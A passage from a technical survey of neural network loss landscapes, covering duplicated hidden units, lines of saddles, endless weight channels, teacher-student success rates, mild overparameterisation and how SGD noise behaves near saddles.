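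The theorem covers only functions of one variable without gradient noise, and it omits the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum once the gradients become small enough, and the power law returns.

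## Duplicated neurons in small perceptrons

Surplus neurons that copy the same teacher unit slow the end of training, when the error is already close to zero. Copies can also form much earlier, while the error is still large, and can then hold the network at a poor solution. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, traced this to the way a small network fits inside a larger one. They studied multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) with one hidden layer and one output. The larger network needs only one more hidden unit than the smaller one. This makes it overparameterised relative to the smaller network, but it may still have too few weights to fit its training data exactly.

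### One critical point becomes a line

Suppose a small network with output Σⱼ vⱼφ(wⱼ·x) has reached a critical point of its training loss. We can replace a hidden unit that has input weights u and a non-zero output weight ζ with two units that both have input weights u, and give them output weights λζ and (1−λ)ζ. With ζ = 2 and λ = 0.3, these are 0.6 and 1.4. The two output weights add up to ζ, so the larger network computes the same function for every λ, including negative values and values above 1.

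The larger network is also at a critical point. Let e be the error f(x) − y on one example. For the squared error, the gradient for each new output weight is Σ e·φ(u·x) over the training examples, which is zero because it is the same sum as for the original unit. The gradient for a copy's input weights is its output weight times Σ e·φ′(u·x)x. In the small network, ζ times this second sum was zero. If ζ ≠ 0, the sum itself is zero, so the gradient for the copy's input weights is zero whatever its output weight.

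One critical point therefore becomes a straight line of critical points, all with the same loss, which runs to infinity in both directions. The argument works for any smooth activation and loss. Any hidden unit can be copied, and Martinelli and colleagues note that the number of such lines grows factorially with the network's width.

### When the line is a trap

To see whether the loss can fall from a point on the line, move the two copies apart. Let their input weights be u + (1−λ)d and u − λd, so that their average, weighted by output weight, stays at u. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and to leading order the loss changes by

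½ λ(1−λ) dᵀAd, with A = ζ Σ e·φ″(u·x) x xᵀ

Here A is a symmetric matrix with one row per input. Fukumizu and Amari proved that the signs of its eigenvalues determine the type of each point on the line if the small network is at a local minimum with positive curvature in every direction.

| Eigenvalues of A | Output weights of the same sign (0 < λ < 1) | Output weights of opposite sign (λ < 0 or λ > 1) |
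|---|---|---|
| All positive | Local minima | Saddles |
| All negative | Saddles | Local minima |
| Some of each | Saddles | Saddles |

Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, extend this to any number of copies. If all eigenvalues of A are positive, the minima are exactly the points where every copy has a positive share of ζ. If all are negative, the minima are the points where one copy has a positive share and every other copy has a negative share. They also prove that copying a unit at a saddle of the small network produces only saddles, so a line can trap training only if the small network was at a local minimum.

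The formula also explains why surplus neurons have soft modes. At a perfect solution every error e is zero, so A vanishes and only the fourth-order term in d remains.

A stable stretch of the line is an unusual kind of local minimum because no barrier surrounds it. The weights could move along the line at constant loss until they reached a saddle, and then descend. Gradient descent on the full training set never does this, because the gradient along the line is zero. Fukumizu and Amari argued that the noise from updating on one example at a time makes the weights wander randomly along the stretch until they pass its end, so the stretch becomes a plateau instead of a trap.

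They tested this on a network with two inputs and three tanh units, started close to a stable stretch. The network trained on 100 examples, one at a time. The error hardly changed for about 50,000 passes through the data, or 5 million updates, and then dropped steeply.

### How often training ends on a stable stretch

Because Fukumizu and Amari chose that starting point by hand, their simulation doesn't show how often a random start leads to such a trap. Martinelli and colleagues measured this for networks with two inputs, one output, 1 to 5 hidden units and no biases. The target was a curved, asymmetric function on a grid of 10,000 points. They followed gradient flow from 100 to 1,600 random starts for each width, and 10% to 30% of the starts ended on a stable stretch.

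These runs were recognisable because at least two of the network's units had the same input weights, and because networks of different sizes computed the same function and so ended at exactly the same loss. When Martinelli and colleagues displaced the weights slightly from one such line, the weights returned if λ was between 0 and 1 and otherwise escaped to a different minimum.

Adding biases removed almost all of these traps. A bias adds a row and a column to A, so the sign condition must also hold in a further direction d. For erf units, it essentially never does. The new diagonal entry is ζ Σ e·φ″(z), where z is the unit's total input including the bias. Since φ″(z) = −zφ′(z) for erf, the entry equals −ζ Σ e·φ′(z)z, a weighted sum of gradients that are all zero at a critical point. A symmetric matrix with a zero on its diagonal can't have only positive or only negative eigenvalues. Unless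 the whole row is zero, the matrix has eigenvalues of both signs, and the entire line consists of saddles. The measurement used a different activation, for which the entry need not vanish, so this argument doesn't apply exactly there.

Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) report in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* that extra outputs have a similar effect. With one output, a zero gradient forces Σ e·φ′(u·x)x to be zero. With several outputs, each has its own sum, and only a weighted combination of the sums has to be zero. If any of the sums is non-zero, the loss can fall when the copies' input weights move apart while their output weights also move apart. The copied minimum is then a saddle for every split in which both copies have a non-zero share, as long as A has no zero eigenvalues.

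Gradient descent can get stuck differently in ReLU networks, where a surplus unit outputs zero and receives no gradient if its input is negative for every training example. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues prove that adding such inactive units to a network at a minimum always gives a minimum of the larger network. Copying an active ReLU unit instead gives only saddles under mild conditions.

### Channels to infinity

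Training can escape the lines of saddles that remain in networks with biases, but it can then meet another obstacle nearby, an endless channel in the loss landscape. Martinelli and colleagues took a converged network with three hidden units, copied one of them with λ = 1.5, and displaced the weights slightly along the direction of most negative curvature. Gradient flow ended at an ordinary minimum on one side of the line and entered a channel on the other, where the output weights of the two copies diverged with opposite signs while their input weights became ever more alike.

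A channel becomes parallel to a line of saddles but can lie far from that line. Theory allows for such runaway behaviour. In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) prove that, for tanh, softplus, GELU and similar activations, gradient flow has only two possible outcomes. Either the weights settle at a critical point, or they grow without limit as the loss approaches a fixed value. The theorem doesn't establish how often either happens.

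To estimate this, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks with biases from standard random starts. The targets were a generalisation of their earlier function and random functions of four degrees of roughness. The networks had 2, 4, 8 or 16 inputs and as many choices of hidden width, and some had two or three hidden layers of 4 units. A run counted as a channel if it met three criteria:

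- The norm of all the weights exceeded 1,000.
- The input weights of at least one pair of units had a cosine distance below 0.001, which means an angle of less than about 2.6 degrees.
- More than 90% of each weight update, measured by its length, lay in the directions that make up the channel.

The paper plots the share of runs in channels for each dataset and architecture but doesn't list percentages. It describes the share as substantial for every dataset. Rougher targets led to more channels. In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in every layer and sometimes in several layers at once. Some channels involved three or more units, which makes them multi-dimensional. The criteria may miss some cases, because they exclude runs that had entered a channel but not yet reached the norm threshold.

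Losses in channels covered much the same range as losses at ordinary minima, so ending in a channel didn't generally mean a worse fit. But the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was clearly higher in channels than at ordinary minima and kept growing during training, so a channel gets steeper across its width while it flattens along its length.

### What the pair of neurons computes

The growing output weights serve a purpose, since they let two nearly identical units compute something that a single unit can't. Let w be the average of their input weights, 2ε the distance between them, and Δ the direction of the difference, with length one. If the output weights are c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε), the large parts contribute

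(a/2ε) [σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)]

to the output, where σ is the activation function. This is the usual numerical approximation of a derivative, and as ε shrinks the pair's total output approaches

c·σ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)·σ′(w·x)

The second term is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate σ′. For softplus, σ′ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and is also the gate in the gated linear units that some language models use.

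For example, consider softplus units with a = 1 and an input where w·x and Δ·x both equal 1. The exact gated term is 0.73106. With ε = 0.1, the large parts of the output weights are ±5 and the pair gives 0.73091. With ε = 0.01, they are ±50 and the error is about a hundred times smaller, so increasing the weights further would improve the approximation very little.

Progress in a channel is slow because the slope along it shrinks as ε³. The loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to ε², while the output weights grow as 1/ε. Under gradient flow, the output weights therefore grow only as the fourth root of time, so making them ten times larger takes 10,000 times as long and reduces the remaining excess loss by a factor of 100. In the simulations, 1/ε never went above a few hundred. To get further, Martinelli and colleagues repeatedly halved ε by hand and then let gradient flow readjust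 the other weights. The loss kept falling, which suggests that the minimum lies at infinity.

Ordinary training doesn't get that far, because gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable where the largest curvature exceeds 2/η, and the curvature in a channel grows as 1/ε². The smallest ε that training can reach is therefore proportional to √η, so a step size 100 times smaller allows output weights only 10 times larger.

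Martinelli and colleagues demonstrated this with two erf units, one input and no biases. The target has a wiggle at zero that one erf can't reproduce but an erf plus its derivative can. The best solution lies at the end of a channel, so no finite weights achieve the lowest possible loss. SGD and Adam easily found the entrance of a channel and got stuck there over about 50,000 epochs. The landscape also contains a second, worse channel and a line of copies that is stable along part of its length, so where a run ends depends on where it starts.

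### Training past the best solution

With noisy labels, duplicated neurons can also lead training away from a good solution. Maleknia and Sato studied the smallest network in which this can happen, with one input, two tanh units and no biases. The target, 2tanh(x), needs only one unit. They trained the network on 100 inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian, using full-batch gradient descent for 2 million steps, once with exact labels and once with label noise of standard deviation 0.2.

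Both runs began almost identically. The loss plateaued, then dropped as the weights entered a region where the network nearly computes the target function. With exact labels, the weights stayed there and the training loss kept decreasing. With noisy labels, the training loss flattened and the weights stayed for a while before moving to a solution that fits the noise. Maleknia and Sato call this sequence a saddle–saddle–attractor scenario, because the weights pass through two regions shaped by saddles before reaching a final state that attracts them from every side.

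Their evidence for the first two regions comes from the Hessian. Along the plateau they found two unstable directions, in which the loss curves downwards. Near the best-generalising solution they typically found one. (The paper calls these positive eigenvalues, because it uses the opposite sign from the usual one.)

The theory of copies predicts these counts. Near zero weights, the loss falls in proportion to v₁w₁ + v₂w₂, which gives one unstable direction per unit. Near the target function, the two units are copies of the best single unit. With one input and no bias, they can move apart in only one way, so A is a single number and there is at most one unstable direction.

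The same theory limits how general the scenario can be. Maleknia and Sato conclude that, under their conditions, almost every starting point leads to the overfitting solution. Their proof shows that only one solution, apart from symmetries such as swapping the units, has the lowest training loss, but it doesn't show that gradient descent reaches that solution. It also assumes that the weights stay bounded, which is false in a channel.

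When A is a single non-zero number, part of the line of copies is always stable, as Fukumizu and Amari pointed out for one-input networks. If A is positive, the stable part is where both output weights have the same sign, and a run that reaches it stays there. The sign of A depends on the label noise. When the noise is weak, flipping the sign of every noise value also flips the sign of A, so A is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The reported runs all left the good solution, but runs with other noise draws should stay there. Those runs would generalise slightly better, because they fit only a single unit to the noise.

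Early stopping, which means ending training before the loss reaches its minimum, can't rely on a flat training loss in this scenario, because the loss is flat both on the plateau and near the best solution. The level of the training loss is also little help in detecting overfitting. By the usual estimate from regression, each fitted weight removes about 1/n of the noise from the training loss, so the loss is about 0.0196 for the single-unit fit and about 0.0192 for the overfitting solution. The error on held-out examples is a better signal, since it is high on the plateau, falls near the target function and rises again as the network fits the noise.

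The formula for A also indicates how long the good period lasts. For a loss averaged over n examples with noise τ, A is typically of order τ/√n, and the time to leave the saddle is inversely proportional to A. Four times as much data, or half the noise, should roughly double this time. Maleknia and Sato didn't test a stopping rule. They leave open how the distance between the best-generalising weights and the nearby critical points depends on the noise, and suggest that knowing this could help refine solutions from early stopping.

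## How often student networks reach zero loss

Copied units and endless channels can stop a run short of the best solution. Measuring how often training fails takes many random starts and a target whose lowest possible error is known. Teacher–student experiments meet both conditions.

Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, made about 100,000 such runs. Their networks have one hidden layer, and the student learns all its weights and biases. The inputs are 10,000 points drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the labels are noise-free. Each run follows gradient flow for up to two hours of processor time, then switches to a second-order optimiser, which also uses curvature, for up to two more. A run counts as a success if its final loss is below 10⁻¹⁸. In the setting they checked, the final losses of converged runs were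 either well above or well below that threshold.

Because of the second stage, the success rate measures which solution a run was converging towards, but not whether gradient descent alone would have reached it in a realistic time.

### Three kinds of teacher

Most studies draw the teacher's weights from a Gaussian. Sandbrink and colleagues compare these standard teachers with two designed kinds. In the most dissimilar teachers, the weight vectors point in directions as far apart as possible, and half of the output weights are +1 and half −1. In the least dissimilar teachers, all weight vectors lie within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, every output weight is +1, and the biases are evenly spaced.

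The table shows the share of completed runs that succeeded for ReLU networks. The student always had exactly as many units as the teacher.

| Teacher | Most dissimilar | Standard | Least dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units, 2 inputs | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 units, 2 inputs | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 units, 2 inputs | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 16 units, 2 inputs | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 units, 4 inputs | 81% | 74% | 54% |
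| 4 units, 8 inputs | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 4 units, 16 inputs | 73% | 63% | 48% |

With two inputs, students reach zero loss much less often as the teacher gets wider. The task is easier with eight inputs than with two. The type of teacher matters about as much as its size, and an eight-unit teacher with dissimilar units is about as easy to fit as a two-unit teacher with similar ones.

The ranking is much the same for other activations. With four units and four inputs, the three kinds of teacher have success rates of 99%, 95% and 91% for tanh and 89%, 66% and 39% for softplus. With eight similar softplus units and two inputs, none of 1,500 runs succeeded. In a test with four units and two inputs, Adam did no better than gradient flow.

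The 16-unit row is the least reliable. Only 267 to 302 of the 1,500 runs for each kind of teacher produced a result, and the paper leaves out the rest. It also applies no convergence test to the runs it keeps, so a run that hit the time limit counts as a failure even if it was still descending. The low rates there may therefore mix stuck runs with slow ones. Each setting also contains only ten teachers, which vary widely in difficulty. (Ten teachers with the 50 students each that the paper describes would make 500 runs, but its table starts from 1,500.)

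### Where the failed runs end

A ReLU unit's output bends at its kink, the line or surface where the unit's total input is zero. The kink lies at a signed distance k = −b/‖w‖ from the origin along the unit's weight vector w, where b is the bias. A unit is out of bounds if all the data lie on one side of its kink. Sandbrink and colleagues sort failures into out-of-bounds minima, where at least one unit is out of bounds, and interior minima, where every unit has data on both sides of its kink. A run in an endless channel would fall into the second group if its units stay in bounds.

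An out-of-bounds unit can be dead or linear. A dead unit is inactive for every example, so it receives no gradient. A linear unit is active for every example, so it adds only a linear function of the input. Its gradient depends on the average error and the correlation of the error with each input feature. Once the network has fitted the linear part of the target, both are zero and the unit stops moving, even if the remaining error has a bend that the unit could fit.

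The most dissimilar teachers produce few out-of-bounds failures and more interior ones. To see whether the directions or the signs of the teacher units cause this, Sandbrink and colleagues gave dissimilar teachers output weights of a single sign and similar teachers an even mixture of signs. Both changes led to success rates only slightly above those of the original least dissimilar teachers, so a teacher needs both varied directions and varied signs to be easy to learn. Same-sign teachers mostly led to units going out of bounds, while mixed-sign teachers mostly led to interior minima.

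The starting weights partly predict the outcome. Sandbrink and colleagues paired each teacher unit with a different student unit to maximise the total starting overlap, counting both the directions and the signs of the output weights. Among runs with the same teacher, this overlap predicted success and out-of-bounds failure better than chance, but not interior failure. It also can't explain the effect of dimension, because with more inputs the overlap shrinks towards zero while success mostly rises.

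### Landscapes small enough to draw

With one student unit and one teacher unit, the landscape can be reduced to two numbers, the angle θ between their weight vectors and the student's kink k. This requires infinite Gaussian data and an output weight that always takes its best value. The loss, as a fraction of its maximum, is then

1 − ⟨σ(z−k) σ(z*−k*)⟩² / (⟨σ(z−k)²⟩ ⟨σ(z*−k*)²⟩)

Here σ is the ReLU, z and z* are the projections of the input onto the two weight vectors and have correlation cos θ, and the angle brackets are averages over the data. The fraction is the squared similarity between the two units' outputs.

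This landscape has no bad minima, but when the student starts at a large angle, its kink travels far from the origin before coming back. Among 10,000 Gaussian points, the farthest one in a given direction typically lies only about 3.9 from the origin. If the kink passes that point, the unit may never return. In simulations with finite data and ordinary gradient flow, units that started at large angles turned away from the teacher, and their kinks moved beyond the data.

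A student with two units and no biases can also be described by two numbers, the angles of its units. If the teacher's output weights have the same sign, every path in the idealised landscape leads to zero loss, whatever the angle between the teacher units. If the signs differ, then at each of the 16 teacher angles tested, some of the 100 starting points lead to a trap where both student units align with the same teacher unit and leave the other unmatched. Paths stay trapped even with biases that adjust slowly.

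With finite data and ordinary gradient flow, same-sign teachers instead become slightly harder than mixed-sign ones. Units cannot be lost beyond the data in the idealised landscape, which suggests that out-of-bounds units cause the extra failures. The effect of the angle between the teacher units is less clear, because the paper's main text reports more stuck students as the angle grows, while its appendix reports more successes.

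### The sign of the output weight

In the one-unit simulations, no student whose output weight a started with the wrong sign ever matched the teacher. The reason is a conservation law like the one for chains of linear layers. Under gradient flow with equal learning rates, a single ReLU unit keeps

a² − ‖w‖² − b²

constant. The students started with a = ±0.1, ‖w‖ = 0.1 and b = 0, so the constant is zero. The output weight could then reach zero only if the input weights and the bias vanished too, which would take infinite time. It can't change sign, and all the unit can do to reduce the error is switch itself off.

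If the output weight learns r times as fast as the input weights and the bias s times as fast, the conserved quantity becomes a²/r − ‖w‖² − b²/s. With r = 10 and the same start, it equals −0.009, so a can pass through zero while the input weights still have a norm of about 0.095.

Sandbrink and colleagues found that such a change works in larger networks. Success rose for all three kinds of teacher when they sped up the output weights and output bias and slowed down the hidden biases by the same factor, and it fell when they did the opposite. The gains came with fewer out-of-bounds units. Changing the relative speeds leaves the loss landscape unchanged, so many of the failures must come from the path that training takes through it. The main sweep changes both speeds together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

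Du, Lee and colleagues had already measured a similar effect of signs in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN* (2018). Their student and teacher networks each apply one filter, a short weight vector, to k separate patches of the input and add up the ReLU outputs with weights a₁ to a_k. The gradient turns the student's filter towards the teacher's if the two sets of output weights have a positive inner product, and away from it if the inner product is negative. In the second case, the student's filter can end up at a bad local minimum, pointing in the opposite direction to the teacher's.

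The experiments used 5,000 random starts per setting and filters of length 6. The success rate depended on (Σa*)²/Σa*², where a* are the teacher's output weights. This ratio is zero if the weights sum to zero and k, the number of weights, if they are all equal.

| Patches k | Ratio 0 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 9 | Ratio 16 | Ratio 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 55% | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
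| 64 | 50% | 51% | 59% | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 57% | 63% | 75% | 90% |

When the teacher's output weights cancel, training is about equally likely to succeed or fail. When they have a large sum, the gradient pushes the student's output weights towards that sum and can correct a wrong start. A teacher with independent Gaussian output weights has an average ratio of 1, so training succeeds from only about half of the starts.

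Restarting solves this problem with little extra computation. Du and colleagues prove that if the starting output weights are small enough, at least one of the four sign combinations of the filter and the output weights leads to zero loss. Even successful runs begin slowly, because a random filter is almost perpendicular to the teacher's. In one simulation with 20 patches, the error dropped briefly, fell slowly for about 200 steps and then fell much faster.

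### One or two extra units

None of these counts involves a student wider than its teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier work in which students twice as wide as some hard teachers rarely matched them, but the clearest published counts for extra width are in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. Its teacher has k perpendicular ReLU units in k dimensions. All output weights are fixed at 1 and there are no biases, which rules out wrong signs and out-of-bounds kinks. The table gives the share of 1,000 random starts that ended at a bad local minimum.

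| Teacher units | Same width | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

With up to five units, gradient descent always seemed to reach zero loss. The largest students tested had 20 units. When the student had one more unit than the teacher, the share of runs that failed to reach zero loss rose quickly with the teacher's size, reaching 49.1% at 19 teacher units, so two extra units may not be enough for much larger teachers.

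A computer calculation with guaranteed precision proved that a true local minimum lies within about two millionths of each candidate point. It did this by bounding the gradient, the smallest curvature and the third derivatives. In the smallest example, which has six units, five student units each copy one teacher unit almost exactly, but each also tilts slightly towards the sixth teacher unit. The remaining student unit points away from that sixth unit.

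The fit at such a minimum can still be good. At 20 units, the average loss is 0.033, about 1% of the loss from the best constant guess (about 3.4).

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain why the old traps disappear. Suppose a student no wider than its teacher is at a bad minimum. Split one unit w into αw and (1−α)w, with α between 0 and 1. As with copied units in general, the network is still at a critical point, and the test is whether the loss falls when the copies move apart. If they move by d and −d, the loss changes, up to a constant factor, by

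dᵀH′d / (α(1−α))

where H′ is the part of the unit's Hessian that comes from its interaction with all the other units and the teacher. If H′ has a negative eigenvalue, the loss falls and the minimum has become a saddle. They prove that at least one unit has this property if the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k.

They couldn't prove that every minimum meets this condition, so they tested it experimentally. For each width from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent from 500 ordinary initialisations and 100 very large ones. Every minimum they found met the condition, and H′ had a negative eigenvalue for every unit, so splitting any unit would have let the loss decrease further.

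The theorem covers only minima that come from splitting a unit of a smaller network. A wider student can also have new minima, and the runs that got stuck with one extra unit must have ended at some of these. The proof explains why the old minima no longer trap gradient descent, but it doesn't show that two extra units are enough.

### Does width also speed up training?

Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, argue that width makes good solutions easier to find and to descend to. They first consider the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive curvature at a minimum. The direction of largest curvature limits the step size, so a large ratio means slow progress in flatter directions.

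Splitting a unit into m copies, each with the same input weights and 1/m of the output weight, divides the curvature along the duplicated input weights by m and multiplies the curvature along the output weights by m. For example, if a minimum has a curvature of 100 along an input weight, 1 along an output weight and no interaction between them, splitting the unit into ten copies makes both curvatures 10 and reduces the condition number from 100 to 1.

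This only works well if the main directions of curvature roughly line up with individual weights. If they mix input and output weights, rescaling can't separate them. An uneven split also helps less than an even one. In general, the paper proves that a wider network has better-conditioned solutions. It describes this as an existence result because it doesn't prove that gradient descent finds them.

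Their second argument concerns the starting point. For networks with one input and one output, they compare the probabilities P of starting within a loss of ε of a perfect solution at widths n and n+1:

P(n+1)/P(n) ≥ 0.156 · S · (n+1)² · ((n+1)/n)ⁿ · (ε/C)^(1/4)

S is the sum of the absolute output weights in the narrower network, and C limits how steeply the loss rises along a nearly flat direction. With S = C = 1, the bound exceeds 1 once the width reaches 5 for ε = 10⁻⁴, or 15 for ε = 10⁻⁸. The derivation also requires all the weights of the solution to lie within the range of the random start, which shrinks as 1/√n. Random starts rarely land so close to a solution, so the formula is little help in predicting where most runs end.

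Sareen and colleagues trained students from the teacher's width up to 16 times that width, with SGD and with Adam. The condition number, the largest curvature and the number of steps to reach the target loss all improved steadily with width. They also saw better conditioning in wider convolutional networks, small transformers and networks trained directly on data. For the fully connected students, they adjusted the starting weights and learning rates to the width. A wider student can be slower if the learning rate stays the same, as the committee machine shows.

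Although these results seem to conflict with the proofs that surplus units slow the final approach, Safran and colleagues found the same slow directions in their setting. With equal widths, the curvature at a perfect solution is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, in every direction. With even one surplus unit, the loss is no longer convex near any solution whose units are all non-zero. It also violates the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the remaining loss and would guarantee exponential convergence.

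The two sets of results concern different directions and different stages of training. Splitting one unit in the one-input network adds two directions with zero curvature. One is completely flat, and the other is the soft mode in which the copies' input weights move apart. The condition number includes only positive curvatures, so it leaves out the soft mode no matter how much that mode delays the end of training.

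The target loss was also too high to show the delay. The fully connected students stopped at a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Under the t^(−3) law for two ReLU units that copy one, the loss reaches that level at a time of about 32, but it reaches 10⁻¹⁸ only at about 1.2 million. A single unit gets from the first level to the second in about 32 units of time. Extra width can therefore reduce the number of steps needed to reach a moderate loss, but add far more steps than it saves as the student approaches an exact match. The transformer runs had no target loss, and the late slope of their loss curves also improved with width. This is some evidence against a slowdown in practice, though it comes from one small text dataset and three widths.

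Safran and colleagues also show that the slow directions are rare. If the copies of a teacher unit move away from a perfect solution at right angles to their weight vectors, the curvature along the path back to the solution depends on the sum of their displacements. It vanishes only when the displacements cancel, and random displacements almost never cancel. But because differences between copies fade slowly, the displacements that remain late in training are mostly ones that cancel.

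## Gradient noise near a saddle

Noise that acts in every direction moves the weights off plateaus, but the noise in SGD's gradients depends on the weights and fades near many saddles. SGD's noise is still commonly said to move the weights off plateaus, and Fukumizu and Amari relied on this idea to explain how training leaves a stable line of copied units.

### Noise added on purpose

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) proved in *Escaping From Saddle Points* that noise can help SGD get past saddles. They add a random vector of length one to every SGD gradient, which guarantees some noise in every direction, including the escape direction. If all saddles are strict and the loss is smooth and bounded, the weights come close to a local minimum after a number of steps that grows as a power of the dimension d. The proof also works without the added vector if SGD's own noise has a non-negligible variance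 in every direction.

The power of d was at least four, which is far too high for a network. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) reduced the dependence to a power of ln d. Its perturbed gradient descent displaces the weights at random when the gradient gets small, then takes a fixed number of steps with the exact gradient. If the loss has not dropped by a set amount by then, the algorithm stops and returns the point from before the displacement.

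The method works because gradient descent stays stuck only when it starts in a thin band around the saddle, and a random displacement almost always lands outside that band. The dimension has little effect on the escape time. A random displacement of length r in d dimensions typically has a component of about r/√d along the escape direction, which adds ln(d)/(2λ) to the escape time in the strict-saddle escape formula. With λ = 0.1, going from 100 weights to a million adds only about 46 time units.

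The theorem assumes that the Hessian changes gradually from point to point. It guarantees that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is small and no curvature is clearly negative. A degenerate saddle fits that description, so the algorithm may stop at one.

Roy and colleagues extended the analysis to models that can fit every training example. They assume that the average squared gradient of a single example is at most a constant times the squared full gradient, so SGD's own noise vanishes wherever the full gradient does, including at saddles. Their method still escapes saddles quickly because it adds Gaussian noise at every step. To reach an approximate minimum with a gradient of size g, it needs on the order of 1/g² gradient evaluations, as with exact gradients, whereas the earlier bound for SGD was 1/g⁴. In this analysis, the noise from the data hinders escape by making the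 direction of most negative curvature harder to follow.

### A saddle that attracts

A model with one weight w shows what happens without added noise. Let the loss on one example be ½xw², where x varies from example to example. An SGD step is then

w ← (1 − ηx)w

Suppose the average of x is −m, with m > 0. The average loss is −½mw², so w behaves like the escape direction of a strict saddle with curvature −m. The gradient noise is (x + m)w, which shrinks in proportion to w.

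Every step multiplies w by a random factor, so the logarithms of the factors add up:

ln|w(t)| = ln|w(0)| + Σ ln|1 − ηx|

Over many steps, the sum approaches the number of steps times the average of ln|1 − ηx|. The weight leaves the saddle if that average is positive and converges to the saddle if it is negative. For small η,

E[ln|1 − ηx|] ≈ ηm − ½η²E[x²]

The first term drives the usual escape from the saddle. The second comes mostly from the noise and is always negative, because a percentage increase followed by an equal percentage decrease shrinks the weight. For example, multiplying by 1.5 and then by 0.5 leaves 0.75 of the original value. When η exceeds roughly 2m/E[x²], the second term outweighs the first and the saddle attracts the weight.

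Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, proved that SGD can be attracted to a saddle that gradient descent escapes. In one example, the per-sample loss near the saddle at w = 0 is xw²/2, where x is 1 or −2 with equal probability. At a learning rate of η = 0.8, gradient descent on the average loss multiplies w by 1.4 at each step and escapes. SGD multiplies w by 0.2 or 2.6, depending on the sample. The product of these factors is 0.52, so a typical run loses almost half its distance from the saddle every two steps. SGD is attracted to the saddle exactly when η is between 0.5 and about 1.28.

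In 2,000 simulated runs at η = 0.8, the weights gathered at w = 0. They still gathered there after Ziyin and colleagues added a w⁴ term that creates two minima at about ±0.71. No run ended at a minimum, although many had started close to one.

The average of w still grows by a factor of 1.4 per step, because w becomes very large in the few runs that draw −2 many times. After 20 steps the average is about 840 times its starting value, while in a typical run w has shrunk to about 0.0014 times its starting value. A proof that the expected distance from a saddle grows therefore doesn't show that runs escape.

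With a smaller learning rate, SGD escapes again, but the escape can be very slow. If x is 1 or −1.1, the best learning rate below 1 is about 0.045, and w then takes about 6,100 steps to grow a thousandfold. Gradient descent on the average loss with η = 1 takes about 140. As the two values of x come closer to cancelling, SGD's escape becomes arbitrarily slow at any learning rate below 1.

The guarantee from Ge and colleagues doesn't apply to this example because the noise vanishes at the saddle and because it grows without limit far away, so a single step can bring even a distant weight back.

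### Where networks have such saddles

Networks have many saddles of this kind because of their symmetries. If two hidden units have the same input weights and the same output weights, every example gives them the same gradient, so no batch can make them differ. Copying a unit creates a line of critical points, and the two copies have equal output weights at its midpoint. A tanh unit whose input and output weights are all zero receives no gradient from any example.

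Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call a saddle Type-II if no single example produces a gradient in the directions where the loss does not curve upwards. In their ReLU network, runs left a saddle with ordinary noise immediately, while runs near a Type-II saddle showed no visible escape until much later.

The 2021 paper also has an example in which a very small network ends at a saddle. Its output is w₂(w₁x)², the input is always 1, and the label is −1 or 2 with equal probability. The best constant guess, 0.5, has a loss of 2.25, and the saddle, where both weights are zero, has a loss of 2.5. At a learning rate of 0.001, the runs reached the best loss within 10,000 steps. At 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the saddle. Training diverged at learning rates only slightly higher, with almost no sign beforehand in the loss.

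Noise also fails to shorten the successive plateaus in deep linear networks, according to Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026). *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* models SGD as gradient flow plus noise that depends on the weights. In a two-layer network with exact labels and aligned, balanced weights, the noise in a mode's learned strength u is proportional to u(s − u), where s is its final strength. The noise peaks when the network has learned half of the mode. On the plateau, when u is a thousandth of s, the noise is only 1/250 of that peak.

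In simulations of a six-layer network, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, with a plateau before each, but took longer.

### Flat directions without noise

The post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies the same problem in models with one or two weights. Each one multiplies a random input x by a polynomial h of the weights, and the average loss is h² plus a constant. With label noise ξ, the gradient on one example is proportional to x(xh − ξ)∇h, so the noise can only push the weights along ∇h.

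Two of the landscapes have a straight valley of lowest loss with a flatter point at the origin. In the first, h crosses zero at a non-zero slope, so the loss rises quadratically on either side of the valley floor. Label noise repeatedly moves the weights off the floor, where the gradient pushes them back towards it and also towards the origin. The runs zigzagged along the valley until they reached the origin. In the second landscape, h touches zero without crossing it, so its slope is zero on the valley floor and the gradient noise is zero there too. Runs stopped wherever they met the valley.

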